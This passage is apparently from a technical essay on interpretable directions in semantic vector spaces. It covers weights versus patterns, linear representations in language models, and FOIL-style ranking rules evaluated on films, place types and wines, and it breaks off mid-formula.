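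These are only rough guides to what an SVM would do. An SVM minimises a different error from least squares, and the default settings that Derrac and Schockaert used also penalise long weight vectors, which may make it fit random labels less closely.

The table applies only to kappa scores computed on the items used for fitting. Derrac and Schockaert probably computed theirs this way, since cross-validation appears only in their later tests of classifiers. On held-out items, a random word would have an expected kappa of zero regardless of the number of dimensions. Setting aside a fifth of the wines for testing would have been an easy safeguard.

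Cover's average is a poor guide to rare words, because small groups are easier to separate. About 95% of the 2^330 labellings put between 147 and 183 wines on each side, but Derrac and Schockaert allowed words found with as few as 50 varieties. Random points in 100 dimensions lie at nearly right angles to each other as seen from the centre, so the direction towards any one of them usually separates it from all the rest, and something similar holds for small groups. Kappa doesn't correct for how much easier small groups are to separate.

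A 37steps blog post on pattern recognition, *curse of dimensionality*, objects that Cover's reasoning treats all labellings as equally probable, which real ones are not. That is a good reason not to use the theorem to predict how a classifier will perform on real words. Random labels are still a useful comparison, because a classifier should do better on a real word's labels than on random ones before anyone names a direction after the word. The comparison is lenient, though, because a word that tracks the length of the reviews would beat random labels without describing the films. Control tests have to rule that out separately.

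### Measuring a property and changing it

If a word passes every such check and its boundary separates new films well, the boundary's normal is a good way to measure the property. However, it may not be the direction a film would move if the property changed.

Take films with two coordinates, where s is how scary a film is and n is how old it is:

x₁ = s + n
x₂ = n

The weights (1, −1) recover scariness exactly, since x₁ − x₂ = s. The second coordinate does not depend on scariness, but it gets a large negative weight because subtracting it removes the effect of age from the first coordinate. If a film became scarier without getting older, only x₁ would change, so the film would move along (1, 0), at 45 degrees to the weight vector.

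Haufe and colleagues explained this problem in 2014 for brain imaging, where it is tempting to read a classifier's weights as a map of the activity behind a mental state. They gave a formula that turns the weights w into a pattern a, which describes how the coordinates change with the property:

a = Cov(x) w / Var(w · x)

Cov(x) is the covariance matrix of the coordinates. If s has variance 4, n has variance 9 and they are uncorrelated, then x₁ has variance 13, x₂ has variance 9, and their covariance is 9. Multiplying this matrix by (1, −1) gives (13 − 9, 9 − 9) = (4, 0). Dividing by the variance of the score, which is 4, gives the pattern (1, 0), as it should.

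Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, make the same distinction for image networks. They call the weights a decoding direction, which extracts a concept from a vector, and the pattern an encoding direction, which writes the concept into it. Researchers usually find a concept in such a network by training a linear classifier on images with and without it. Doumanoglou and colleagues point out that this gives only an approximation of the decoding direction, because of noise in the features, and that researchers often use it for tasks that need the encoding direction, such as testing whether the concept influences a prediction. A simple estimate of the encoding direction is the difference between the average vectors of the two groups of images. Haufe's formula gives exactly that direction for a classifier fitted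 by least squares.

Derrac and Schockaert use the normals for both purposes. Ranking films by scariness requires weights, which a normal provides. But to describe how two films differ, they find the word whose normal is closest to the vector between the films, and that vector is a change in position. In the example, two films of the same age that differ only in scariness are separated by a vector along (1, 0). Its cosine with the weights for "scary" is 0.71. Suppose reviewers use "gothic" for films that are both scary and old, so that its weights are (1, 0). The cosine for "gothic" is then 1, so they would describe one film as more gothic than the other, although the films differ only in scariness. Comparing patterns instead of weights would give the right answer, with a cosine of 1 for "scary" and 0.82 for "gothic".

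### Properties that vary together

One weakness of patterns is that they also reflect correlated properties. If older films tend to be scarier, with a covariance of 2 between s and n, the pattern for scariness becomes (1.5, 0.5). It describes how films differ on average as scariness increases, including in age, so moving a film along it would change both its scariness and its age.

Rankings have the same problem when two properties are closely related. If the properties follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r, the probability that they rank a random pair of items in the same order is ½ + arcsin(r)/π. For example, if sweetness and yellowness had a correlation of 0.9 across a set of wines, a perfect ranking by sweetness would also put the yellower wine higher in 86% of pairs. Someone who checked that ranking against colour could easily name the direction "yellowness", even though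 it ranks wines by sweetness.

The wine space contains such mixtures. The cluster for "very light yellow color" includes "light gold" but also "citrus palate" and "ripe pear", which describe taste. Whether the direction represents a colour, a taste or simply the difference between white and red wine hardly affects the ranking, but it matters for an explanation. Only wines that combine these properties differently, such as sweet reds and dry yellow whites, can show which one it represents. If the collection has none, adding more wines like those already in it will not help.

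Even independent properties are hard to recover if nothing labels them. Suppose scariness s and humour t are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. Then (s + t)/√2, or "scary and funny", and (s − t)/√2, or "scary but not funny", are also independent and normally distributed with the same variance. The films' positions alone give a program no basis for choosing one pair over the other. *From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same ambiguity in factor analysis, which explains many correlated measurements by a few hidden factors. The data determine the subspace that the factors span, but any rotation of the factors within it fits equally well.

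Locatello and colleagues proved a general version of this in 2019. Without assumptions about the model or the data, no unsupervised method is guaranteed to recover the independent factors behind a dataset, because for any set of factors, infinitely many other sets that mix those factors together would produce the same data.

This result applies only partly to directions found with words, because the words are labels. Reviewers write "scary" and "funny" but have no common word for the difference between the two, so training a boundary on "scary" favours one direction over others. But the words only favour distinctions that people bother to name. Nothing guarantees that these distinctions are independent of each other or match the separate causes of differences between films, and "gothic" in the example above is a mixture even though it has a good direction.

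### The choice of distance

Rotating a space doesn't change how films rank along a direction, but stretching it can. In the earlier example of six films, the step from film C at (3, 1) to film D at (4, 3) gave "scary" the direction (1, 2). A new film at (2, 5) scores 12 along this direction, and film E at (5, 3) scores 11, so the new film ranks higher.

Doubling every horizontal coordinate moves C to (6, 1) and D to (8, 3), and the widest margin now has the normal (1, 1). The new film, now at (4, 5), scores 9, while E, now at (10, 3), scores 13. The order of the two films has reversed, although the reviews are the same and only the scale of one axis has changed. This happens because the SVM finds the widest margin, and width depends on how distance is defined.

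Adjusting the directions to undo the stretch preserves the rankings but changes the angles between the directions. For example, (1, 2) and (2, −1) are perpendicular, but after the stretch, the vectors that give the same rankings are (½, 2) and (1, −1), which are at an angle of 121 degrees. Derrac and Schockaert use angles to select salient directions, build clusters and describe how two items differ, so these steps also depend on the scale of the axes.

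They have some justification for their choice, since multi-dimensional scaling makes straight-line distance approximate the difference between texts. They also mention that rescaling the dimensions is a common way to model a change of context. Rescaling preserves betweenness, because a point on the line between two others stays there, but it may change comparisons of similarity. Likewise, the angle between two named directions describes the films only relative to one way of measuring their differences.

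In the internal vectors of a neural network, ordinary distance lacks even this justification. Park and colleagues therefore proposed a "causal inner product" for language models in 2024. An inner product is a rule for multiplying two vectors, such as the dot product, that determines lengths and angles. Theirs makes concepts perpendicular if they can vary independently of each other, such as a word's language and its grammatical gender. They estimate it as xᵀM⁻¹y, where M is the covariance matrix of the vectors that the model uses to score possible next words. Under this inner product, the direction that measures a concept is also the direction that changes it, so the gap between weights and patterns disappears. For the estimate, they assume that concepts that can vary independently are also statistically independent across the vocabulary, which may be only roughly true of real vocabularies.

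### Properties that no line can hold

Some properties don't fit on a line, whatever measure of distance is used. If the twelve months are placed on a circle, like the hours on a clock, a direction pointing towards July ranks them by how close they are to midsummer and gives March and November the same score. A second direction at right angles would tell those two apart, and together the two directions would identify every month. But neither direction ranks the months by which comes later in the year, and if January counts as later than December, no ranking could, because going round the circle would make each month later than itself. Engels and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models arrange days of the week and months in circles.

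A linear classifier can still pick out a single month, since each point on a circle is furthest out in some direction. Cover gave the example of a quadrilateral's four corners, any one of which can be put first by choosing a suitable direction. He contrasted this with four points where one lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, and no direction can put that inner point first or last.

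A direction cannot rank items by how close they are to a middle value. Wines with pleasant acidity, for example, lie between flat wines and sour ones, so a direction can rank wines by acidity but not by how well balanced the acidity is. In Derrac and Schockaert's wine space, "too acidic" and "nice acidity" are in the same cluster, named "bitter almonds". The direction may capture how much reviewers notice the acidity, but it cannot express the difference between the two. This limitation comes from replacing the convex regions of Gärdenfors's theory with directions, since a region in the middle of the space can represent balanced wines.

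Other properties may matter only in one part of the space, or take a different form in each part. Shafran and colleagues model this by dividing a language model's internal vectors into overlapping regions, each with a centre and ten local directions. They fitted between about 1,000 and 32,000 of these regions to 100 million vectors from each of several layers of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. One region in the Llama model covers films, and its local directions separate genre-related themes. Another covers the word "National", and its directions separate the contexts in which the word appears.

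Shafran and colleagues tested whether the regions were useful by trying to change the model's output, moving its internal vectors towards the centre of a region. In most settings this worked better than using the directions found by sparse autoencoders, often scoring about twice as high on a combination of fluency and relevance to the intended concept. This is good evidence that location carries information that a list of global directions misses. It doesn't show that global directions are wrong for properties like scariness, which could easily extend across many regions. Within a region, the local directions are again determined only up to rotation, so Shafran and colleagues treat the subspace those directions span as meaningful, rather than any single direction.

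### Why properties might lie along directions at all

Named directions often work despite these ways to fail, and for spaces made from word counts there is a simple reason to expect this. In the original vectors, each word's weight is a coordinate, so films lie in order of that weight along a straight axis. If the distances between films were ordinary distances between these vectors, classical MDS would give the same coordinates as principal component analysis, which rotates the space and keeps the dimensions along which the points vary most. A word whose weight varies along those dimensions would still have a direction.

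Derrac and Schockaert use angles instead of ordinary distances. For vectors of equal length, the squared ordinary distance falls linearly as the cosine rises. The squared angular distance does nearly the same for items that share few weighted words, so the argument holds approximately. But it applies to how strongly reviewers associate a word with a film, which may or may not match how much of the property the film has.

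Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, derive the existence of directions in language models from the architecture. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, scores each possible next word by taking the dot product of its last internal vector with a vector for that word. The parts of the network that move information between positions in a text also apply linear maps. Saurez and colleagues argue that anything the model passes through these linear steps must be available in linear form.

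Their theorem concerns what they call communicable features. A feature f is communicable if it has the same value in at least two contexts and some vector w, obtained from the linear step, satisfies

w · h(c) = g(f(c))

for every context c, where h(c) is the model's internal vector and g turns the feature's value into a number. If two contexts have the same value of f, the right-hand sides are equal, so their internal vectors must have the same dot product with w. Whatever else differs between the contexts has to lie at right angles to w. From this they conclude that the information about f lies in a subspace that doesn't depend on the context, and that for a yes-or-no feature this subspace is a single direction.

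The conclusion follows quickly because the definition of a communicable feature, one that a linear step can read, assumes most of it. The substantial claim is that the features a model needs for its output are communicable in this sense, and the architecture makes that plausible. If "scary" and "terrifying" are both likely next words in a horror review and unlikely in a cookery book, the last internal vector has to differ between the two contexts in a way that dot products can detect. As Saurez and colleagues point out, it is also efficient for related words to share directions, because there are far more words than dimensions.

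But the theorem doesn't remove the difference between weights and patterns. The proof splits each internal vector into a part that carries the feature and a remainder at right angles to w. There are many ways to do this, although the paper states that there is only one. With the film vector (s + n, n) and w = (1, −1), the relevant part could be (s, 0), leaving (n, n), or it could be (s/2, −s/2), leaving (n + s/2, n + s/2). Both splits satisfy the stated conditions. The architecture guarantees a direction for reading a communicable feature, but doesn't determine the direction in which the model writes it.

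Saurez and colleagues also trained a small transformer with a non-linear output network in place of the usual linear one. Its task was division modulo 97, where numbers wrap round like hours on a clock. The model reached about 95% accuracy on held-out problems, while a linear probe on the same internal vectors reached about 20%. In some runs with different random starting values, the model arranged the numbers in a circle, and in those runs the probe succeeded too. So a network can hold all the information it needs in a form that no linear probe can read, at least if its design doesn't require a linearly readable form.

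Their theory also predicts that a word provides the direction for its own meaning. They tested this by comparing the vector for a class name, such as "France", with the vectors for descriptions that avoid the name, such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower". Across four sets of classes in Llama 3 8B, the name's vector was closer to descriptions of its own class than to those of other classes in 86% to 98% of attention heads (the components that move information between positions).

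When the names' vectors were used as a classifier, the best single head picked the correct animal class out of six 84% of the time, but the correct emotion out of six only 52% of the time. Guessing would be right 17% of the time, and both results look somewhat better than they are because the best head was chosen after the fact. So a word's own vector seems to be a better guide to concrete categories than to emotions, which are closer to the qualities that relative properties describe.

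Saurez and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem may not cover features that act through non-linear parts of the network, such as the mechanism that determines which positions attend to which. They also do not settle when a feature with many values occupies a single direction, as a relative property requires, and when it needs several.

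## Rules built from rankings, and how well they predict

In the UK it is illegal to buy beer under the age of 18, so it must be illegal to buy whiskey too, since whiskey is stronger. This is called a fortiori reasoning, and it needs two rankings that rise together, here the strength of drinks and the legal age for buying them. Derrac and Schockaert use named directions in the same way to classify films, with rules such as "if x is scarier than *The Shining*, x is a horror film". If such rules predict the categories of new items about as well as classifiers that use the raw coordinates, the rankings have kept most of the information needed to predict those categories.

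Reasoning from a ranking works in only one direction. Schockaert and Jameel, in *Plausible Reasoning Based on Qualitative Entity Embeddings*, imagine a university that forbids its staff to travel in business class. It presumably forbids first class as well, but nothing follows about economy class. This conclusion requires the relation "more expensive than", because a list of travel classes would only show that economy and first class are each one category away from business class.

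Van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues (2024), in *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning*, give a formal definition, which comes from the study of legal precedent. Each case has a value on several dimensions, and each dimension has an order that shows which values favour which outcome. An old case G with outcome s forces the same outcome on a new case F if F is at least as strong for s on every dimension:

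G(d) ⪯ₛ F(d) for every dimension d

Suppose a court has judged a 30-year-old with five previous offences to be at high risk of reoffending. If youth and previous offences both count towards high risk, the court must judge a 24-year-old with ten offences the same way. The definition assumes that a dimension counts in the same direction whatever the values of the others. Van Woerkom and colleagues repeat a counterexample from the legal literature, in which rain and heat are each a reason not to go jogging, but rain on a hot day may be a reason to go.

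A few exceptions in real data can ruin strict reasoning of this kind. Van Woerkom and colleagues applied it to 5,873 records from COMPAS, software that assesses the risk of reoffending in the United States. The outcome was whether the person reoffended within two years. Only 8% of the records were consistent, meaning that no other record forced the opposite outcome. One of the records that caused the most conflicts was that of a 49-year-old woman with no previous offences who reoffended. It forced the outcome "reoffends" on about 5,000 other people, some 2,300 of whom did not reoffend. Similarly, if IMDb listed one gentle comedy under horror, strict a fortiori reasoning would make every scarier film a horror film.

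### How the program learns a rule

Derrac and Schockaert therefore use a variant of FOIL to choose which comparisons to rely on. *Learning Logical Definitions from Relations* (Quinlan, 1990) introduced FOIL, a program that learns logical definitions from examples. FOIL builds one rule at a time. Each rule starts with no conditions, so it covers every example. FOIL adds conditions that raise the proportion of positive examples among those covered, until no negative ones remain. It then deletes the positive examples that the rule covers and begins the next rule.

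In the variant, every condition places the item y either above or below a particular item x₀ on one of the rankings. The program has access only to the rankings, not the coordinates. A film space of 100 dimensions has 200 rankings, and any of the 15,000 films can serve as x₀, so there are up to six million possible conditions, counting "above" and "below" separately, though many cover the same training films.

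*The Shining* would appear in a rule only if it were at the point where the ranking best separates horror films from the rest. The film at that point need not be a horror film, and if it were obscure, the rule would mean little to most readers. The rule about *The Shining* is an illustration, and neither paper includes a rule that the program learned.

To choose a condition C, the program looks for the highest weighted information gain:

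WIG(C) = pos_C · ( log₂(pos_C / (pos_C + neg_C)) − log₂(pos / (pos + neg)) )

Here pos and neg are the numbers of positive and negative examples that the rule covers before the program adds C, and pos_C and neg_C are the numbers it covers afterwards. The part in brackets measures how much the share of positive examples has risen. Multiplying by pos_C favours conditions that keep many positive examples. In Quinlan's illustration, a rule covers 18 positive and 54 negative examples, and two conditions would each remove all the negative ones. The condition that keeps ten positive examples has a gain of 20, and the one that keeps six has a gain of 12.

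The six invented films A to F from earlier score 1, 4, 5, 10, 11 and 14 on the "scary" direction. If only E and F are horror films, two of the six examples are positive before any condition is applied, and log₂(2/6) is −1.58.

| Condition | Horror films covered | Other films covered | Gain | Laplace accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| scarier than C | E, F | D | 2 × (−0.58 + 1.58) = 2.00 | 0.60 |
| scarier than D | E, F | none | 2 × (0 + 1.58) = 3.17 | 0.75 |
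| scarier than E | F | none | 1 × (0 + 1.58) = 1.58 | 0.67 |

The program picks "scarier than D". The last column gives the estimated reliability of each rule, (pos + 1) / (pos + neg + 2), where pos and neg now count the examples the finished rule covers. The added numbers pull the estimate toward 0.5 when a rule covers few examples. A rule that is right about both films it covers gets 0.75, and one that is right about 98 out of 98 gets 0.99.

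One condition is enough here, but the program generally keeps adding conditions until another would not improve the gain or the rule has five. A rule with two conditions might be "if x is less sweet and less fruity than most wines, x is a savoury red". Rules with several conditions can also express some of the interactions that the strict definition rules out. For example, scariness may count towards horror only in films below a certain rank for *hilarious*.

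Derrac and Schockaert stop adding rules once they cover 95% of the positive examples. Then they run the program again with the classes swapped, to learn rules for films that are not horror. In the example, the second run would produce "if x is less scary than E, x is not a horror film", which correctly classifies A, B, C and D and has a Laplace accuracy of 5/6, or 0.83.

Each condition selects one side of a hyperplane, so the items that satisfy all the conditions of a rule lie in a convex region. This recovers part of Gärdenfors's theory, in which natural concepts are convex regions. But a class usually needs several rules, and the union of several convex regions may not be convex. Schockaert and Jameel propose a simpler representation that would keep each concept convex by giving it a lowest and highest permitted rank on every ranking.

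### Softened comparisons and the vote

A strict condition treats a film one place above *The Shining* exactly like a film 1,000 places above it, and ignores a film one place below. Derrac and Schockaert replace it with a degree between 0 and 1. If r(y) is the number of items that rank below y, the degree to which y ranks above x₀ should be

1 / (1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(x₀)) / B))

where B controls how gradual the change is. With B = 500, a film level with *The Shining* gets 0.5, a film 500 places above it gets 0.73 and a film 1,500 places above it gets 0.95. A film 500 places below still gets 0.27.

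Both papers give the formula without the minus sign in front of the rank difference. In that form, the film 1,500 places above *The Shining* would get only 0.05, although, according to the accompanying text, support should grow with a film's lead over x₀. If the program had used this form, the scariest films would have received most of their support from the rules against horror, and the softened rules would have scored far below the strict ones. The softened rules usually scored higher, so the error is probably only in the written formula.

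The degree to which an item satisfies a rule is the lowest degree to which it satisfies any of the rule's conditions. The program multiplies this degree by the rule's Laplace accuracy to get the rule's score, which is negative if the rule is against membership in the class. It then adds the scores of the five most accurate rules and assigns the item to the class if the sum is above zero.

Suppose we add a seventh film at (4.5, 3) to the example. It scores 10.5, between D and E, so it satisfies both "scarier than D" and "less scary than E". With strict comparisons the sum is 0.75 − 0.83 = −0.08, so the program classifies it as not horror. Softening the comparisons doesn't change the result, because the film is one place away from both D and E and satisfies both conditions to the same degree. The rule against horror has more weight because it is based on four examples rather than two. For the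 same reason, rules against membership will tend to outweigh rules for membership when a class is rare.

### The cost of readable rules for films

Derrac and Schockaert tested the rules on 130 yes-or-no questions about the 15,000 films. The questions covered 23 genres, seven age-rating criteria (such as whether the British rating was 15 or stricter) and the 100 most common plot keywords on IMDb, such as "murder" and "beach". They used five-fold cross-validation, training a classifier on four fifths of the films and testing it on the remaining fifth, then repeating this until they had tested on every fifth once.

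Their main measure is the F1 score, which, like kappa, is more informative than accuracy for rare classes. It combines precision P, the share of the items picked by the classifier that belong to the class, with recall R, the share of the class that the classifier picks:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

In the earlier kappa example, the classifier that marked 80 films and found 40 of the 50 with the word has a P of 0.5, an R of 0.8 and an F1 of 0.62. The one that always answered "no" has an F1 of zero.

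The table gives average F1 scores in the 100-dimensional spaces, including those for place types and wines. "Rules" means the version with B = 500 for films and a proportionally smaller B for the other domains. One SVM uses the coordinates of the space, and the other uses the original word weights.

| Task | Rules | SVM, coordinates | SVM, words | Nearest neighbour | Betweenness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
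| Film genres | 0.581 | 0.624 | 0.607 | 0.507 | not tested |
| Film age ratings | 0.863 | 0.887 | 0.879 | 0.831 | not tested |
| Film keywords | 0.214 | 0.357 | 0.356 | 0.226 | not tested |
| Foursquare places | 0.592 | 0.676 | 0.358 | 0.715 | 0.730 |
| GeoNames places | 0.340 | 0.362 | 0.172 | 0.323 | 0.345 |
| OpenCYC places | 0.329 | 0.355 | 0.205 | 0.372 | 0.400 |
| Wines | 0.386 | 0.564 | 0.236 | 0.546 | 0.543 |

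For genres and age ratings, the readable rules score only slightly below the SVM on the same space, by 0.043 and 0.024 respectively, and above nearest neighbour. For keywords, they score far below the SVM, partly because of the choice of B. Their F1 reaches 0.277 with B = 100 but falls to 0.041 with B = 2,500. Accuracy rises to 91% with the larger B, so the rules must be predicting "no" almost every time. This is probably because rules against membership dominate. With a large B, such a rule keeps much of its weight even for films that clearly violate its conditions.

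The remaining gap between the rules and the SVM is mostly in specific keywords. Relative to the SVM, the rules did best on common themes such as "murder", "police" and "hero", and worst on "new-york-city", "beach" and "drunkenness". In 2014, Derrac and Schockaert attributed a similar pattern to the choice of directions. The salient directions represent broad properties, and none is likely to represent something as specific as helicopters. Films with helicopters may still lie close together in the space, where an SVM can find them, but a few comparisons along broad directions can only roughly locate that region.

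The rules had looked much better in the 2014 results, scoring 0.581 on genres against 0.516 for the SVM on coordinates and 0.375 for the SVM on words. Derrac and Schockaert concluded that the rules performed at least as well as standard methods. By 2015 they were tuning the SVM separately for every class and discarding some negative training examples when positive ones were rare. This raised the two SVMs' scores to 0.624 and 0.607, so the rules' apparent advantage in 2014 had come from comparing them with weaker SVMs.

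The 2014 and 2015 papers report the same film scores, to three decimal places, for both the rules and the decision trees on named directions. That is odd, because they describe the method differently. In the 2014 paper, each direction belongs to a single word and the program stops when its rules cover a majority of the positive examples, whereas the 2015 paper describes averaged directions and 95% coverage. The 2015 paper probably reuses the 2014 results, in which case its film scores don't test the averaged directions.

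The genre scores also need careful interpretation. Derrac and Schockaert kept IMDb's genre labels out of the texts they used to build the space, but reviewers often name genres, and "horror movies" is one of the salient directions. A rule that assigns films to the horror genre because they rank high on "horror movies" may predict well, but it hardly explains anything. The age ratings are a better test of whether rules explain decisions, because a rating depends on things like violence, and a rule that uses the *violence* direction would give a reason that someone could dispute.

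### Place types and wines

The rules do worse with fewer items. The place tests used 9 categories from Foursquare, 7 from GeoNames and 93 from OpenCYC, with between 391 and 923 place types in each test. The wine test had 14 categories, such as "savory red", and only 122 wines. Derrac and Schockaert conclude that the rules need many training items, and that reliable directions are also harder to find when there are so few items.

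The rules had one success, on GeoNames in 20 dimensions, where their F1 of 0.396 was the highest of any classifier, compared with 0.33 for both the SVM on coordinates and nearest neighbour. But that F1 is an average over only seven categories, and in 100 dimensions the rules scored below the SVM on coordinates.

Nearest neighbour gives an item the category of the most similar training item. That training item also serves as a readable reason for the decision, though not always a good one. A music school is most similar to a jazz club, so nearest neighbour put it under "Arts & Entertainment". The betweenness classifier looks for two training items of the same category with the new item approximately between them. It found the music school between an auditorium and an elementary school, so it correctly put it under "Professional & Other Places".

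To measure betweenness, the program drops a perpendicular from the new item to the line through a pair of training items. If the perpendicular lands between them, its length shows how far the new item is from being exactly in between. If it lands outside, the pair doesn't count. The method can work even when no single training item is similar enough. For example, the nearest neighbour of "veterinarian" was "photography lab", but "veterinarian" also lay between "animal shelter" and "emergency room". On the 93 OpenCYC categories, betweenness did significantly better than nearest neighbour in 100 dimensions. Derrac and Schockaert didn't run it on films because 15,000 films would give over 100 million pairs to consider.

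They also built an a fortiori classifier that has no named directions. If item c belongs to a class and item d doesn't, the vector from d to c points towards membership. If the vector from another member b to a new item has nearly the same direction, the new item should belong to the class too. The classifier searches the training items for the b, c and d that best fit this pattern, or the equivalent pattern for non-membership.

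In 100 dimensions, the classifier scored 0.724 on Foursquare, 0.404 on OpenCYC and 0.554 on wines, all far above the rules. A fortiori reasoning itself therefore can't be why the rules do badly in small domains. The problem must lie in the named directions or in how FOIL selects comparisons from them. For example, the wine space has no direction that exactly represents tannin, but the vector from a soft red to a tannic one may still capture the difference. An explanation from this classifier would have to name three wines instead of a property.

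### Trees on directions and trees on coordinates

The rules and the SVM use different information and learn from it in different ways, and either or both of these differences could explain the gap between them. Decision trees allow a cleaner comparison, because Derrac and Schockaert used the same program, C4.5, to train one set of trees on the raw coordinates and another on the items' positions along the named directions. A tree classifies an item through a series of checks on whether some number is above a threshold. Each cell in the table gives the F1 score for the named directions, then the score for the raw coordinates.

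| Task | 20 dimensions | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film genres | 0.461 / 0.473 | 0.502 / 0.483 | 0.515 / 0.480 | 0.512 / 0.455 |
| Film age ratings | 0.820 / 0.815 | 0.807 / 0.810 | 0.817 / 0.780 | 0.816 / 0.798 |
| Film keywords | 0.102 / 0.112 | 0.164 / 0.165 | 0.199 / 0.195 | 0.210 / 0.201 |
| Foursquare places | 0.533 / 0.512 | 0.382 / 0.534 | 0.485 / 0.399 | 0.367 / 0.453 |
| GeoNames places | 0.274 / 0.163 | 0.374 / 0.178 | 0.229 / 0.172 | 0.277 / 0.198 |
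| OpenCYC places | 0.211 / 0.216 | 0.262 / 0.245 | 0.274 / 0.263 | 0.218 / 0.229 |
| Wines | 0.402 / 0.367 | 0.405 / 0.365 | 0.374 / 0.324 | 0.432 / 0.315 |

The named directions score higher in 20 of the 28 comparisons, including all seven in 100 dimensions. Many of the differences are small, and the raw coordinates do clearly better in some comparisons, especially on Foursquare, where they score 0.534 to the directions' 0.382 in 50 dimensions and 0.453 to 0.367 in 200. Foursquare has only nine categories, so one or two of them can change the average substantially. In Derrac and Schockaert's 2014 tests on films in 100 dimensions, the directions' advantage in F1 score was statistically significant for genres and age ratings, but not for keywords.

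This is moderate evidence that the directions suit learners of this kind, and weaker evidence that their names matter. A tree that works with raw coordinates can only cut the space at right angles to an axis, so it needs many cuts to approximate a slanted boundary. The named directions allow slanted cuts and provide twice as many features as there are coordinates, but so would 200 random directions. Derrac and Schockaert did not test random directions, so the table can't show how much of the advantage comes from choosing directions that fit words. Later papers mostly use trees too, but keep them shallow so that a person can read them.

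Schockaert and Jameel write of the 2015 experiments that classifiers with only the rankings "can be as accurate" as those that use the vectors. This is true of the trees. For films, it is true of the rules when they are compared with nearest neighbour, but not when they are compared with a well-tuned SVM.

### What a rule explains

The rule classifier decides by a vote of five rules, so a full account of those rules accurately explains its decision. A single rule is only part of that explanation, which is longer than the example of *The Shining* suggests. Each rule has up to five conditions, so a full explanation may have to report 25 comparisons, along with each rule's weight and how well the item satisfies that rule.

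Softening can even make a rule false when it is quoted to a user. A film ranked 500 places below *The Shining* still satisfies "scarier than *The Shining*" to degree 0.27, which may be enough to classify it as horror if the other rules are weak, even though it is not scarier than *The Shining*. The strict version of the classifier avoids this problem but lowers F1 further, from 0.581 to 0.558 for genres and from 0.592 to 0.500 for Foursquare.

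A rule is also only as clear as the labels of its terms. A comparison on "vhs" or "his life" may predict just as well as one on "scary", but a reader learns much less from it, and F1 scores don't measure that difference. Derrac and Schockaert argue that explanations from the rules can help users judge whether to trust a decision, but their experiment with users covered only nearest neighbour and betweenness.

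Someone who prefers the SVM for its higher scores also can't use the rules to explain its decisions. The SVM in these tests measures how close a new film is to certain training films and adds up the results with positive and negative weights. It does not compare films by scariness. If the rules and the SVM both classify a film as horror, the rule explains only the rule classifier's decision. The SVM may have classified it that way because the film lies near a group of low-budget sequels. Finding the reason would require examining the SVM itself.

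Derrac and Schockaert accept that the SVM predicts better for films, but argue that rules are quicker to train than a carefully tuned SVM and combine easily with facts about directors and actors. Schockaert and Jameel add that experts or paid volunteers could correct a ranking by hand, which would not be feasible with raw coordinates.

According to the reply, the rules could also make predictions about films that have no reviews yet, and so no point in the space. If an article describes a forthcoming film as "even scarier than the Shining", the rules could already predict that it will be a horror film, while an SVM could not do so until reviews were available. The prediction needs only the order of the films, because a film ranked above *The Shining* is also above every film ranked below *The Shining*. It therefore satisfies any condition "scarier than x₀" where x₀ is *The Shining* or a film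 ranked below it.

This is an advantage in principle, but Derrac and Schockaert did not test it. A single comparison leaves most conditions undecided, including any that concern other rankings or a film scarier than *The Shining*. Such comparisons are also hard to find. Derrac and Schockaert searched without success for sentences about *The Shining* and *The Hunger Games*. Comparisons involving an unreleased film are most likely to come from the people selling it, so they may be biased.

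## Experiments that reshape the space to improve its directions

A rule about scariness needs an accurate ranking of scariness, and some of the rankings that Derrac and Schockaert's procedure produces are clearly wrong. In a space built from their data on place types, the direction for "spooky, creepy, scary" ranks "hallway" first and "fence" second. Ager and colleagues list the top three place types for ten directions, and "fence" appears for six of them, including both "amazing, dream, awesome" and "dead, hole, death". They attribute the errors to the use of MDS, which aims to fit the distances between items and doesn't guarantee accurate rankings.

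### How an outlier reaches the top

Their illustration is a plane containing grey circles and squares and one red triangle, with one direction for lightness and another for squareness. Suppose squareness is the horizontal coordinate and lightness the vertical one, and that the grey shapes are spread evenly between 0 and 1 on both. The triangle is unlike all of them, so it has to lie far away. It could go at (2, 2) or (−1, −1), which are equally far from the grey shapes as a whole. It would rank first on both squareness and lightness at (2, 2), and last on both at (−1, −1). Ager and colleagues think it belongs roughly at (−1, −1), but the distances alone give no reason to prefer that position.

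*Disentangling Low-Dimensional Vector Space Representations of Text Documents* (Ager, 2021) describes a Bollywood film that ranked near the top on a variety of directions. The film had few reviews, and their vocabulary was specific to Bollywood, so it was very unlike the other films.

Rankings can also be wrong for items that aren't outliers. "Landscape" and "national park" rank just below "mountain" on the direction for "steep, climb, slope" because they are similar to mountains. Their distances from "mountain" are reasonable, but a landscape need not be steep.

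People photograph fences often, so the direction for "fence" may also point partly towards items with a lot of text, as directions learned from yes-or-no labels can. Ager and colleagues attribute the high ranks of "fence" mostly to its being an outlier, but their remedy would help in either case because it accounts for how often a word occurs, not just whether it occurs.

### Moving the items

The remedy uses the word clusters from the original procedure. For each cluster, Ager and colleagues count how often its words occur with each item and compute a PPMI weight from the total. Sorting the items by this weight gives a target ranking. Using whole clusters makes the weight less dependent on one word. Reviewers of a violent film may never write "violent", but they will probably write "bloody" or "gory". A film whose reviews mention "violent language" won't rank high if the cluster's other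 words are rare in those reviews.

Finding directions that exactly reproduce a set of rankings is computationally hard. Using the PPMI weights themselves as target scores would be easy, but it would destroy too much of the original similarity structure. Ager and colleagues therefore look for the smallest change to the existing scores that puts them in the right order. For a direction v and items o, they choose target scores τ(o) that minimise

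Σ (τ(o) − v · o)²

on the condition that τ never falls as the PPMI weight rises. This is called isotonic regression. Here is an invented example for "spooky".

| Place type | PPMI weight | Score before | Target score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fence | 0 | 9 | 5 |
| Park | 0.3 | 2 | 5 |
| Hallway | 0.8 | 4 | 5 |
| Graveyard | 2.1 | 7 | 7 |

Fence should come last but has the highest score. The smallest correction gives fence, park and hallway their average score of 5 and leaves graveyard's score unchanged. Graveyard is now on top, but the other three places are tied and so still not in the target order.

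A small neural network then adjusts the items and the directions together:

h = tanh(W o + b)
g = D h

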